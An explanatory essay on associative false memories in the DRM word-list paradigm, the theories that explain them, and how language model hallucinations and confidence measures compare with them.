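# Confident false memories from association, and whether language models hallucinate in the same way

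## The two kinds of error and how they are measured

A false memory is a memory of something that did not happen, or that happened differently. Some false memories come from association. For example, a person who hears the words "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream" may report a few minutes later that "sleep" was among them. Psychologists produce this error deliberately with the Deese–Roediger–McDermott (DRM) procedure. James Deese published the first version in 1959, and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived it in the 1990s. The experimenter lists close associates of a word such as "sleep" but leaves out the word itself, which is called the critical lure. In the first experiment of *Creating False Memories* (Roediger and McDermott, 1995), the lists had 12 words each, and subjects recalled the lure 40% of the time.

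Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, make an error that looks similar. Given the words "Barack Obama was born in the city of", a model may continue with "Chicago" instead of the correct answer, Honolulu. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and notes that Obama's name and "Chicago" often occur together in the text that models learn from. A fluent, false statement by a model is called a hallucination, though the term here does not imply that the model experiences anything.

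### Remembering a list and completing a sentence

Memory researchers use two main kinds of test. In a recall test people produce the words themselves, usually by writing down whatever they remember in any order. In a recognition test they see a mixture of studied and new words and answer "old" or "new" to each. Miller and Wolford (1999) used both in *The Role of Criterion Shift in False Memory*. An experimenter read out lists of 15 words at 1.5 seconds per word. After half of the lists, participants had two minutes to write down what they remembered. At the end everyone received a sheet of 72 words, 36 of which they had heard, and circled "old" or "new" beside each.

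Participants also described the quality of their memories. In one experiment, they marked each word they called "old" with an R if they consciously recollected hearing it (a remember judgement) or a K if they just knew it had occurred. In the other, they rated every word from 1 (definitely old) to 6 (definitely new). Ratings like these are needed to test whether confidence separates true memories from false ones.

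A language model answers a question by repeating one small step. The program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(f_i) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

Here f_i is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A decoding rule then picks one token, adds it to the text, and the computation starts again. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. For example, if "Chicago" had probability 0.6 and "Honolulu" 0.3, greedy decoding would always give "Chicago", while sampling would give "Honolulu" about three times in ten. This process doesn't look up or check the fact unless the model is connected to a search tool.

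Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are the numbers adjusted in training, and on the prompt, which is the text the model is given. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone. The Obama question on its own tests this knowledge. If the prompt also contains a paragraph giving Honolulu as Obama's birthplace, the question mostly tests whether the model can find and copy a word.

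A person taking a DRM test no longer has the list in view, whereas a model that receives the list in its prompt does. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that, in a related task, a word the model has just generated stays in the context window (the stretch of text the model can process at once). The model can therefore retrieve the word directly, without source monitoring, the process by which people work out where remembered information came from. Asking about facts in the weights removes the material from view, but it also removes the study episode, since the model never saw "Obama" and "Chicago" on a particular list that it must now report on. Neither test puts a model in quite the same position as a person trying to remember which words were on a list they heard earlier.

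### Hits, false alarms and the cut-off

In a recognition test, a hit is an "old" response to a studied word, and a false alarm is an "old" response to a word that was not on the list. Hits mean little on their own, because someone who answers "old" to everything gets a hit on every studied word. Signal detection theory therefore measures separately how well a person tells old words from new ones and how readily that person answers "old". *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard formulas.

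The theory supposes that each test word evokes some degree of familiarity. Studied words feel more familiar on average, but familiarity varies from word to word, so the two distributions overlap. The person sets a cut-off, called the criterion, and answers "old" to anything above it. The measure d′ is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

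H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0. A d′ of 0 means that the person cannot tell the two kinds of word apart. The usual measure of the criterion is

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

which gives the distance of the cut-off from the neutral point where the two distributions cross. Negative values mean a readiness to say "old".

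AUROC summarises performance over all possible cut-offs. It is the area under the curve that plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the cut-off moves from very strict to very lax. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen studied word feels more familiar than a randomly chosen new one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If familiarity is normally distributed with the same standard deviation for studied and new words, AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ converts a position on the standard normal curve back into a proportion.

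An invented example shows why the choice of new words matters. Someone answers "old" to 80% of studied words, 10% of unrelated new words and 65% of related lures. The z values are 0.842, −1.282 and 0.385, which give:

| Studied words compared with | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated new words | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Related lures | 80% | 65% | 0.46 | −0.61 | 0.63 |

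The person in this example has one memory and one cut-off. Unrelated words average 0 on the scale, related lures 1.67 and studied words 2.12, and the cut-off is 1.28. The value of c changes sign only because the neutral point moves when the comparison changes. To bring false alarms to related lures down to 10%, the person would have to raise the cut-off to about 2.95, which would also reduce hits to about 20%.

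A confidence scale can therefore be good at detecting one kind of error and nearly fail at detecting another. Averaging over both kinds can hide the failure. If the test contained nine unrelated words for every related lure, the AUROC over all new words would be 0.90, which looks good.

These calculations rest on assumptions that recognition data may not meet, including equal variance. Equal variances would give a slope of 1 when hits are plotted against false alarms in z units, but Miller and Wolford obtained a slope of 0.76. In their data, familiarity varied more among presented words than among unpresented words. Stanislaw and Todorov's formula for the area under the curve when variances are unequal is Φ(intercept/√(1 + slope²)). With a slope of 0.76 for both comparisons, the invented example yields areas of about 0.93 and 0.67, so the contrast between them remains.

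The assumption of a single cut-off is more contentious. A high rate of "old" responses to lures could mean that lures feel very familiar, or that people set a laxer cut-off for words that fit the theme of a list. Miller and Wolford argued for the laxer cut-off. They added lists that contained the critical word so that they could measure hits as well as false alarms for it. Wixted and Stretch (2000) replied in *The Case Against a Criterion-Shift Account of False Memory* that real false memories would explain the same data just as well. Hit and false-alarm rates alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

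Interpreting a d′ requires knowing which two kinds of word it compares. In the table above, a low d′ for related lures means that people confuse them with studied words. *False memory in a second language* computes a different index, "critical-lure d′", for which a high value means a strong illusion. It compares "old" responses to critical lures with "old" responses to control words that play the same role for lists nobody studied. If the person in the example also said "old" to 10% of these control words, this index would be 1.67.

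### Confidence in a model's answer

These measures need one adjustment for language models. In a recognition test, the experimenter decides which words are old, and the ordinary (Type-1) analysis measures how well people's responses separate old words from new ones. When a model answers questions, the items to sort are its own answers, so the analysis measures how well some measure of confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. Psychologists call this Type-2 signal detection, and *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes its application to language models. AUROC then becomes the chance that a detector rates a random error as more likely to be a mistake than a random correct answer. The closest human counterpart would use only the "old" responses and compare people's confidence in their hits with their confidence in their false alarms, which is a different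 calculation from the one in the table.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A model that assigns 95% confidence to every right answer and 94% to every wrong one gets a perfect AUROC, although its 94% is badly misleading. A model that assigns 95% to every answer gets 0.5. Calibration measures whether the percentages match the actual share of right answers.

Researchers mainly measure a model's confidence by its token probabilities, the agreement among its samples, or the confidence it states. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts 27 methods into these three groups, labeled token-level, consistency-level and self-verbalized.

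Token probability is the probability the model assigned to its answer while generating it. For a one-token answer, this is the probability of that token. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes how, for longer answers, researchers may use the likelihood of the whole sequence or adjust it for length. Three tokens at 0.9 each multiply to about 0.73, so without an adjustment a long answer looks more doubtful than a short one merely because it is long.

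To measure agreement among samples, researchers ask the model the same question repeatedly, with sampling switched on, and check how often the answers match. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) gives the rationale that a confident model should give stable answers. Researchers have to decide what counts as a match, because "Chicago" and "Chicago, Illinois" are different strings that name the same city. Stable answers can still be false, so some researchers compare answers across different models, which often make different errors. For one-token answers sampled from the model's unaltered probabilities, agreement adds little to token probability, because the share of samples reading "Chicago" approaches the probability of "Chicago" as the number of samples grows.

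Stated confidence is the text a model generates when the prompt asks how sure it is. *ConfTuner* (2025) treats "Confidence: 80%" as a sequence of tokens, with a probability for each number the model might have given instead. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) uses the probabilities of the tens and units digits to turn a coarse "95%" into a finer estimate. A mixed method, P(True), shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and measures the probability of the token "true".

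Confidence-based detection flags an answer when a signal of this kind falls below a threshold. The signals are not interchangeable, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* warns that the choice of measurement can change which signal looks better even when the answers stay the same. A claim that a model was "confident" in a wrong answer therefore needs to specify which signal was used.

### Three separate claims

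The question whether people and models make the same error runs together claims that need different evidence.

The claim that people's and models' errors look alike is about behaviour, so researchers can test it without looking inside a brain or a model. They can use word lists and factual questions to compare which wrong answers people and models give, how often they give them, and how the rates change as the wrong answer becomes more strongly associated with the material.

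Matching error rates do not establish that the errors have the same cause. A model trained on human writing has learned which words people use together, so it could favour "sleep" after "bed", "rest" and "tired" whatever process it uses. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction between reproducing a human pattern and reproducing it in a form that fits an existing model of memory. Evidence about cause has to come from interventions, such as changing what people study or blocking part of a model's computation, and from recordings of what happens inside each system when it makes an error.

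Testing the claim that confidence checks miss both kinds of error requires confidence scores for related errors, unrelated errors and correct answers, from both people and models. The claim could be true even if the errors have different causes, because any system whose confidence rises with strength of association will tend to be confident in closely associated errors. If the causes are the same, the claim could still be false, because a person might have other information to check against, such as a memory of the voice that read the list, while a model answering from its weights might have nothing comparable.

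## Theories of why people remember what did not happen

A common version of the "sleep" list has fifteen words: bed, rest, awake, tired, dream, wake, snooze, blanket, doze, slumber, snore, nap, peace, yawn, drowsy. Two theories dominate research on why people then remember hearing "sleep". According to the activation-monitoring account, "sleep" becomes active in a person's mind, and the person mistakes it for a word they heard. According to fuzzy-trace theory, people remember hearing "sleep" because it fits a stored summary of what the list was about. Each theory includes a process that produces the error and another that can prevent it, which is one reason researchers have had trouble deciding between them by experiment.

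### Activation and monitoring

The activation-monitoring account assumes that a person's vocabulary forms a network in which related words are linked. Hearing "bed" activates the entry for "bed", and some of that activation spreads to linked words, including "sleep". Hearing "rest", "awake" and "tired" each adds a little more activation to "sleep". The list words have other links too, but they converge on "sleep", so activation builds up there. The person may consciously think of "sleep" and rehearse it along with the list, or the word may become active without the person noticing.

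At the test, "sleep" comes to mind easily or looks familiar on the page. The person then has to decide whether they heard the word or only thought of it, which is the monitoring half of the account. Monitoring takes attention and effort, whereas activation spreads more or less automatically. A false memory results when activation is strong and monitoring fails.

The main predictor of the error is backward associative strength. To measure it, researchers show people a list word such as "bed" and ask for the first word that comes to mind. The share of people who answer "sleep" is the strength of the link from "bed" to "sleep", and the average over the fifteen words is the strength for the whole list. This average is about 0.43 for the "sleep" list and about 0.05 for a list built around "butterfly". Deese found in 1959 that it correlated 0.87 with how often people recalled the lure. In a later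 set of 55 lists the correlation was 0.73, so backward strength accounted for about half of the variation in false recall between lists.

The direction of the link matters. In those 55 lists, how readily "sleep" evokes "bed" had almost no relation to false recall. This fits the account, because nobody heard "sleep", so it would not have sent activation to "bed". However, in *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm*, Coane, McBride and colleagues (2021) cite work in which links from the lure to the list words did have an effect of their own, which they count as a difficulty for the account.

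Some lists also break the pattern. The list for "king" has fairly high backward strength, yet only about 10% of people recall "king" after hearing it. Monitoring might explain such cases. People recall the lure less often from lists whose words they remember well, which would make sense if remembering a list well helps them reject words that were not on it.

A person might reject "sleep" in several ways. In *Feelings of Contrast at Test Reduce False Memory in the Deese/Roediger-McDermott Paradigm*, Cadavid, Beato and colleagues (2021) distinguish between reasoning from an absence ("I would remember hearing that") and recalling something that rules the word out. For example, the person may recall noticing, while hearing the list, that "sleep" was the obvious missing word. Or they may notice at the test that they remember hearing "slumber" but not "sleep", and conclude that "slumber" is why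 "sleep" seems familiar.

To look for this feeling of contrast, Cadavid and colleagues gave 140 students six-word lists, each associated with three lures. The test included either one or all three of a list's lures. Students tested on all three lures accepted them less often, and least often when the lures were also easy to identify as themes. The researchers concluded that seeing several lures alongside studied words made the contrast easier to feel. But acceptance rates don't measure what students felt, and a test with many theme words could instead have made them more cautious about all such words.

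Strong associations thus have opposing effects on false memory, because they make the lure more active but also easier to spot as the missing word. The account can therefore attribute a high error rate to activation and a low one to monitoring, unless the experimenter measures either process separately.

### Judging where a memory came from

The activation-monitoring account takes its idea of monitoring from the source monitoring framework, a general theory that Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) set out in *Source Monitoring*. The framework covers word lists as well as dreams, imagined events, eyewitness reports and ideas that people mistake for their own.

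The framework's central claim is that memories usually don't include a record of their source. Marcia Johnson and Karen Mitchell explain in an encyclopedia entry, also titled *Source Monitoring*, that people infer the source from the qualities of what comes to mind. Memories of things seen or heard tend to contain more perceptual detail and more about time and place than memories of things imagined, which tend to contain more traces of deliberate mental work, such as the effort of forming an image.

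When a person recalls the list, "bed" comes back with some trace of the speaker's voice and perhaps of its place at the start, while "sleep" comes back with less of this detail because the person produced it themselves. If they had thought of "sleep" deliberately, they might remember doing so and reject it, but it came to mind with hardly any effort, so they have little memory of thinking of it. If the memory of "sleep" happens to be fairly vivid, or the memories of the real words are fairly faint, the person can't tell them apart by their detail. Heard and self-produced words overlap in detail, much as they overlap in familiarity in signal detection theory, so the person has to set a standard for how much detail counts as having heard a word.

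People can make this judgement quickly, from a general impression, or slowly, by searching for more evidence. Johnson and Mitchell give the example of someone who vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party and then recalls that Frank was out of town. People tend to take the slower route when a mistake would have serious consequences. They make more errors when they have little time or are distracted. Johnson, Kounios and Reeder (1994), in *Time-Course Studies of Reality Monitoring and Recognition*, suggested that different kinds of information may also become available to the judgement at different rates.

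Under this framework, the same process produces right and wrong answers, so a false memory can occur without any malfunction. The framework does much less to explain why the intruding word is "sleep" and not "pillow". It assumes the person has already thought of "sleep", and spreading activation offers a reason why they would.

### Exact words and general meaning

Fuzzy-trace theory, which Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna developed, can explain a false memory of "sleep" even if the word never came to mind during the list. It proposes that people store two kinds of memory in parallel. Verbatim traces hold the particulars of each word, such as the sound of "tired" in the speaker's voice. Gist traces hold meaning, here something like "words to do with sleeping". Verbatim traces fade faster than gist traces.

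What happens at the test depends on which trace the test word brings back. "Tired" is a good cue for its own verbatim trace, and it also fits the gist, so the person has two grounds for accepting it. "Sleep" has no verbatim trace of its own, but it fits the gist very well. Nieznański, Ford and Obidziński (2023), in *Representation of shared surface information and false memory for abstract versus concrete*, describe three possible results:

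- The gist makes "sleep" feel generally similar to what the person studied. The theory calls this familiarity.
- A very strong gist can produce phantom recollection, an illusory experience of the details of hearing "sleep" on the list.
- "Sleep" can bring back the verbatim trace of a studied word such as "slumber", and the person realises that the list contained that word instead. This is recollection rejection, and it prevents the error.

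Fuzzy-trace theory explains why people often make remember judgements about lures through phantom recollection. Activation-monitoring theory instead holds that the person may have thought of "sleep" while listening to the speaker, and so recollects a real moment and only misjudges what happened in it.

### Separating the processes with different instructions

An ordinary recognition test can't tell familiarity from phantom recollection, because both lead to the answer "old". Brainerd, Reyna and their co-workers therefore developed conjoint recognition, which changes the question instead of the list. In the original version, three groups study the same words and take a test containing studied words, related new words and unrelated new words. One group accepts only studied words, another accepts only related new words, and the remaining group accepts both. Each process should then lead to a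 different pattern of answers when "sleep" appears:

| Process that "sleep" triggers | Accept only studied words | Accept only related new words | Accept both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recollection rejection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Phantom recollection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Familiarity | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row is based on the assumption that the person says yes under all three instructions. Familiarity alone doesn't show whether the word was studied or merely related.

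The processes can then be estimated by subtraction. Let R be the probability of recollection rejection, and P the probability of phantom recollection when R does not occur. Let F be the share of acceptances that come from familiarity or guessing. If people guess at the same rate under each instruction, the acceptance rates for "sleep" are

studied only = (1 − R)P + F

related only = R + F

both = R + (1 − R)P + F

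Suppose the three groups accept "sleep" 55%, 51% and 75% of the time (invented numbers). Subtracting the first rate from the third gives R = 0.20. Subtracting the second from the third gives (1 − R)P = 0.24, so P = 0.30. F is then 0.31. Of the 55 percentage points of false alarms in the ordinary test, 24 come from phantom recollection and 31 from familiarity and guessing. How often people accept unrelated words shows how much of F is guessing. In practice, guessing rates differ between instructions, so researchers fit all the rates together in a branching model called a multinomial processing tree.

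The accuracy of these estimates depends on the tree. Later researchers changed the procedure so that one person could answer every type of question, and changed the tree to match. Nieznański and colleagues applied two versions to the same experimental manipulation and reached partly different conclusions. A good fit also shows only that the answers follow the pattern two traces would produce, not that two traces exist.

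### What delay shows

Fuzzy-trace theory makes a fairly clear prediction that memory for studied words should fall faster than memory for lures, if studied words depend partly on verbatim traces and lures depend on gist. Activation-monitoring offers no obvious reason for a difference. *The Trajectory of Targets and Critical Lures in the Deese/Roediger–McDermott Paradigm* (Coburn, Dogra and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 40 articles in which researchers tested memory for the same lists at two or more delays.

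In most experiments that tested people after a delay, memory for studied words fell steeply, especially over the first two days. Results for lures, the related words that people had not studied, varied more. Toglia, Neuschatz and Goodwin tested recall immediately, after one week and after three weeks, and found that recall of studied words dropped while recall of lures held steady. Thapar and McDermott found that both dropped over seven days, though recall of studied words dropped more steeply at first. In other experiments, people recalled lures more often as time passed. Across delays from one day to two months, people commonly recalled a larger proportion of the lures than of the studied words. Results from recognition tests were more mixed.

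Coburn and colleagues concluded that lures last longer in memory than studied words, as fuzzy-trace theory predicts, but did not consider this decisive. Supporters of activation can reply that fifteen words each activated "sleep" while the person heard "bed" only once, so "sleep" may have started out stronger. That reply came after the prediction, and it would be more convincing if lures with greater backward strength outlasted studied words by more.

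Fuzzy-trace theory has more trouble explaining errors after very short delays. People falsely recognise lures within three or four seconds of seeing a list of four words, when their verbatim traces should still be available and recollection rejection should work well. Coburn and colleagues think spreading activation explains these errors better. A supporter of fuzzy-trace theory could answer that people also extract gist within seconds, and that verbatim traces allow rejection but don't guarantee it. This answer seems reasonable, but it weakens the link between the errors and the fading of verbatim traces.

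One experiment in the review, by Goh and Khoo, tested the theories against each other more directly by varying how many associations the list words had with one another. On a gist account, a closely connected list should have a stronger gist, so people should remember its lure better after a delay. But a week later, people recalled more lures from the loosely connected lists. An activation theory can explain this if the words in a closely connected list cue one another at recall and crowd out the lure. However, the number of links between words is only a rough measure of shared meaning, and only two experiments in the review combined connectivity with delay.

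The experiments on delay share some weaknesses. Many included an earlier recall test, and a person who writes down "sleep" once is more likely to write it down again. Others compared different people at each delay. Researchers also often failed to report how delay affected unrelated new words, which makes it harder to rule out that people had simply become more willing to say "old". Coburn and colleagues doubt that explanation, because being more willing to say "old" should have raised "old" responses to studied words as well.

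Sleep might strengthen some memory traces more than others. Mak, O'Hagan and colleagues (2023), in *A registered report testing the effect of sleep on Deese-Roediger-McDermott false memory*, gave 488 people 20 lists of eight words and tested them either at once or 12 hours later, after a night's sleep or a day awake. People who had slept recalled more studied words than those who had stayed awake. They also recalled more lures once the analysis adjusted for the other wrong words people wrote down. Sleep could have strengthened both kinds of trace, or helped activation to spread while also improving monitoring. Fuzzy-trace theory had allowed for sleep to raise or lower false memory, depending on which traces it strengthened, so the result adds detail to the theory more than it tests it.

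### What the type of list shows

Ordinary DRM lists mix association with shared meaning. For example, "bed" and "sleep" often occur together and also belong to the same topic. Researchers have built lists to separate the two, but the results don't all support the same explanation.

Coane and colleagues compared two kinds of list for the lure "dog". One contained associates such as "bone" and "bark", and the other contained associates that were also animals, such as "cat" and "wolf". The lists had the same backward strength, so a simple activation account predicts equal errors, but the animal lists produced more. Brainerd and his co-workers tested 120 four-word lists that varied in association and shared meaning. Shared meaning predicted false recognition at every level of backward strength, but backward strength predicted it only when shared meaning was weak. Supporters of the activation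 account can reply that activation also spreads between concepts with common features, and that free association does not capture all of this spread. This reply has a precedent in older network theories, but those who make it must give up the idea that backward strength measures everything that matters.

Results from other lists favour the activation account. For the lure "fall", Hutchison and Balota combined words about stumbling with words about autumn. Such a list has two gists, each supported by only half of the words, yet it produced as many false memories as an ordinary list with the same backward strength. A later experiment gives fuzzy-trace theory some support. Presenting the two meanings in separate blocks increased false recall on a delayed test, perhaps because each block left a lasting gist.

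Fuzzy-trace theory has a harder time explaining lists whose words are linked to the theme only through other words that aren't on the list. "Faucet", "yacht" and "pool" have no direct association with "river", but they lead to it through "water", "boat" and "swim". People who study such lists almost never guess that "river" is the connection, and they tend not to write it down in recall, but on a later recognition test they accept it more often than they should. It is hard to see what gist they could have extracted if they cannot identify the theme. Activation that spreads two steps through a network would produce this result.

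People also falsely remember "sleep" after studying similar-sounding words such as "sleet", "keep" and "steep", which raises the question of what counts as gist. A network that links words by sound can explain the error. Fuzzy-trace theory normally defines gist as meaning, so its supporters have attributed the error to a failure of recollection rejection. Nieznański and colleagues object that a failed check does not explain why people were inclined to accept the word. They tested people on abstract shapes with no obvious meaning and found that the model's gist parameter still contributed to false recognition. They suggest that gist may include patterns of surface features. This would let the theory explain the error, but it would blur the line between gist and verbatim traces.

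Lists based on sound cause more errors than lists based on meaning when the test comes within seconds, but fewer when it comes later. If similar-sounding words leave a gist, it must therefore fade unusually quickly. People also more often say they remember a lure when the list was based on meaning, and that they merely know it was on the list when the list was based on sound.

People even form false memories of invented words that resemble other invented words. Both theories have trouble explaining this, since a new string of letters has no meaning and no existing place in a network. Global matching models explain it better. They store each item as a list of features, compare the test item with everything in memory and add up the similarities. In one such model, MINERVA2, each similarity is cubed before the addition. Suppose the lure "sleep" has a similarity of 0.6 to each of the fifteen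 stored words, while a studied word has a similarity of 1 to itself and 0.5 to the other fourteen. The totals are 15 × 0.6³ = 3.24 for the lure and 1 + 14 × 0.5³ = 2.75 for the studied word. With these illustrative values, the lure seems more familiar than a word that was on the list, even though the model uses neither spreading activation nor theme extraction.

Coane and colleagues concluded that no theory readily accounts for all the results, and that global matching is currently the most flexible. They and their collaborators ran many of the experiments in the review, including some still unpublished. The model's flexibility is also partly a weakness, because researchers can choose which features it stores. To explain why the pattern of sound and meaning errors reverses over time, they have to let each feature's weight change with delay.

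Both kinds of theory predict that young children will make fewer of these errors than adults, so finding this age difference would not show which is right. Fuzzy-trace theory holds that children extract less gist, while activation theories hold that their associations are weaker or less automatic.

### What a machine would have to do

These theories differ on what would make a machine's error the same kind as a person's. Under activation-monitoring, the input words would have to activate the absent word inside the machine, and activate it more when the associations are stronger or more numerous. Researchers would also need to find a check that distinguishes words the machine received from words it merely activated. Weakening the activation should then reduce the errors, and disrupting the check should increase them. A language model that answers "Chicago" because the word is strongly associated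 with Obama might meet the first requirement. If it has no such check, its error matches only the activation part of the human one.

The source monitoring framework attributes false memories almost entirely to errors in judging where a piece of information came from. A machine that made errors in the same way would have to infer the source from imperfect signs, such as how much detail accompanies the information, and its errors would have to increase as the signs for different sources became more alike. If it could look up the original list, or if every item carried a reliable source label, it would not be solving the problem that people face.

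For fuzzy-trace theory to apply to a language model, the model must store exact wording and meaning in ways that researchers can affect separately. Damaging its record of the wording while leaving its record of the meaning intact should make it accept more lures, and restoring the wording should let it reject them. Researchers could run a version of conjoint recognition by changing the instructions in the prompt, but this would measure the pattern of the model's answers, which is not enough on its own to show that there are two stores. Phantom recollection is harder to test because the theory defines it partly as a conscious experience. A model could generate false details about when "sleep" appeared, but the generated text could not establish that the model had such an experience.

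Global matching theories require the least of a system. It only has to represent words by their features and respond to their summed similarity to the input, without checking sources or keeping a separate record of exact wording. By that standard, many machines could make the same kind of error as people, including simple ones that nobody would describe as remembering.

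## Word-list experiments with people

In 1959 James Deese wanted to predict which wrong words people write down when they recall a list they have heard once. He made 36 lists, each containing the 12 most common associates of a word that he left out. The list for "needle", for example, was thread, pin, eye, sewing, sharp, point, pricked, thimble, haystack, pain, hurt and injection. Some lists reliably led people to write down the missing word, but the list for "butterfly" never did. Deese was mainly interested in why the lists differed, and he found that it depended on the strength of the backward associations, meaning how strongly the listed words bring the missing word to mind.

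Hardly anyone followed up Deese's work. Roediger and McDermott counted 14 citations of his paper since 1969, only one of them after 1983. One likely reason is that psychologists had assumed, since Frederic Bartlett's work on stories in the 1930s, that people reconstruct meaningful material, and so make mistakes with it, but reproduce simple lists by rote. Earlier experiments with lists had given them little reason to doubt this. In a 1979 experiment, people falsely recognised synonyms of studied words 20% of the time, compared with 17% for unrelated words.

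### The first experiment of 1995

Roediger and McDermott began with six lists, nearly all chosen because they had produced the most errors in Deese's study. The missing words were "chair", "mountain", "needle", "rough", "sleep" and "sweet". Roediger read the lists aloud to 36 students in a class on human memory, at about 1.5 seconds per word. After each list, the students had two and a half minutes to write down the words they remembered, with instructions not to guess.

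The students recalled 65% of the studied words and 40% of the lures, about the same rate as for studied words from the middle of a list. Other wrong words appeared on only 14% of the lists, so students were not writing down whatever came to mind. When they wrote down a lure, it was in the last fifth of the words they wrote 63% of the time and in the first fifth 2% of the time. Recalling the other words may have helped bring the lure to mind, or students may have written down the words they were surest of first.

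A few minutes after the last list, the students rated 42 words on a four-point scale from "sure new" to "sure old". The test included studied words, critical lures, unrelated words, and weakly related words, such as "floor" for the "chair" list. The two middle rows of the table were calculated by subtraction from the paper's figures.

| Rating | Studied words | Critical lures | Weakly related words | Unrelated words |
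|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure old | 75% | 58% | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Probably old | 11% | 26% | About 21% | About 2% |
| Probably new | 9% | 8% | 35% | 18% |
| Sure new | 5% | 8% | 44% | 80% |

Students called 86% of studied words and 84% of critical lures "old" (the sum of the top two rows), a difference too small to be reliable. For more than half of the lures, they were sure the word had been on the lists.

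Three features of the experiment may have raised these numbers. The lists were among Deese's most effective at producing false recall. The students had also tried to recall every list before the recognition test, and many had written down the lures then. Finally, the test sheet grouped the words by list and put the lure at the end of each group, so students read several related words just before it.

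### The second experiment

The second experiment dealt with most of these problems. Roediger and McDermott made 24 lists of 15 words, and each of 30 students heard 16 of them in a recorded male voice. After each list, a tone or a knock signaled whether the student should recall it or do arithmetic for two minutes. Students could not know in advance which it would be, so they had no reason to listen to some lists more carefully than others. The later recognition test mixed words from all 24 lists in random order, including lures from the eight lists the student had not heard.

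Students recalled the lure for 55% of the lists, compared with 47% of the studied words from the middle positions. The higher rate for lures fell just short of statistical significance. In the recognition test they marked each "old" word as one they remembered or one they merely knew had occurred:

| Type of word | Called "old" | Share of "old" responses marked "remember" |
|---|---|---|
| Studied, list recalled earlier | 79% | 72% |
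| Lure, list recalled earlier | 81% | 72% |
| Studied, arithmetic instead | 65% | 63% |
| Lure, arithmetic instead | 72% | 53% |
| List word, list never heard | 11% | Under half |
| Lure, list never heard | 16% | Under half |

Even students who had not heard a lure's list accepted the lure slightly more often than other words, but the gap between 16% and 72% shows that the lists caused most of the error. Recalling a list first made false recognition more common, but it also occurred without recall. Students who had written a lure down later recognised it 93% of the time. When they had recalled a list without writing its lure, they still accepted the lure 65% of the time, compared with 50% for studied words they had failed to recall.

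One student noticed that the lists seemed designed to make her think of a missing word. She was the only one who never recalled a lure, and the researchers replaced her. Keeping her among the 30 participants would have lowered the 55% by about two percentage points.

### What a remember judgement reports

Roediger and McDermott expected students to mark the lures "know", because most false alarms in earlier experiments had received that answer. This makes sense if an error comes from a word that feels familiar for no obvious reason. The instructions told students to answer "remember" only if they had a vivid memory of the word being spoken, such as something distinctive in the speaker's voice, the word before or after it, or what they were thinking at the time. Students still answered "remember" for more than half of the lures they accepted.

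People can also give details about a lure when an experimenter asks for them. Coane and colleagues cite work in which people confidently attributed lures to a source, which in this kind of test may be, for example, one of two voices. *Often Wrong but Never in Doubt* (DeSoto, 2011) describes an experiment in which Dewhurst and Farrand asked people to explain their judgements about words from categories such as planets and relatives. One person said they remembered "cousin" because "brother" and "sister" had been there. In 36% of false "remember" judgements, the explanation referred to an association or to a word the person had thought of during study. This fits the activation-monitoring idea that people recollect a real moment and misjudge what happened in it.

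A similar mix-up might explain why earlier recall raised the share of remember judgements for lures from 53% to 72%. A student who had written "sleep" on a recall sheet really did remember writing it. Students were supposed to judge only whether they remembered hearing the word, but some may have confused hearing it with writing it.

A common objection is that "remember" may just mean "very sure". In signal-detection terms, a person could use one scale of familiarity, answering "old" above one cut-off and "remember" above a higher one. Roediger and McDermott replied that some experimental changes affect remember judgements and confidence ratings differently. Their own data show a hint of this. After arithmetic, students called more lures than studied words "old" (72% against 65%) but marked slightly fewer lures "remember" (about 38% of all lures, against 41% of all studied words). Two fixed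 cut-offs could not produce this reversal if familiarity were equally spread for both kinds of word. But the reversal is small, and a single scale can produce it if familiarity varies more among studied words than among lures, as Miller and Wolford's data suggested.

*Does the Experience of Remembering Differentially Influence the Factual Accuracy of Recognition* provides stronger evidence that the two judgements differ. In its experiment, people chose between a picture they had seen and a very similar one. Overall, they were right 80% of the time at the highest level of confidence and between 61% and 68% of the time at lower levels. But when they reported no experience of remembering, higher confidence did not go with higher accuracy. Remember judgements therefore carried information that confidence alone did not. They still don't prove that an event happened, since people make them about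 lures too.

Students in the 1995 experiment had to mark every "old" word R or K, so they couldn't report that they had only guessed "sleep" was on the list because the other words were about sleeping. Dewhurst and Farrand added "guess" as a third option. But guessing alone doesn't explain the 1995 results well, because students mostly chose "know" when they accepted words from lists they had never heard.

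### Confidence and accuracy

Confidence can still be useful when people make confident errors, as long as they are generally less sure of their errors than of their correct answers. In the first 1995 experiment, students were sure of 87% of the studied words they called old and 69% of the lures they called old. The AUROC for these "old" responses is only 0.59, pooled over all the students and counting ties as half.

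The same calculation for weakly related words gives about 0.94, because students were rarely sure of those errors. Someone using these ratings to find mistakes would have caught nearly all the false alarms to words like "floor" but done little better than chance with words like "chair".

A DRM list has only one lure, which limits what researchers can learn about confidence. Roediger and DeSoto instead used lists of words from categories, such as birds or vegetables. Published norms rank the members of each category by how often people name them. "Eagle" comes first among birds and "raven" twentieth. The experimenter can leave several words out of each category's list and compare errors on common and uncommon ones.

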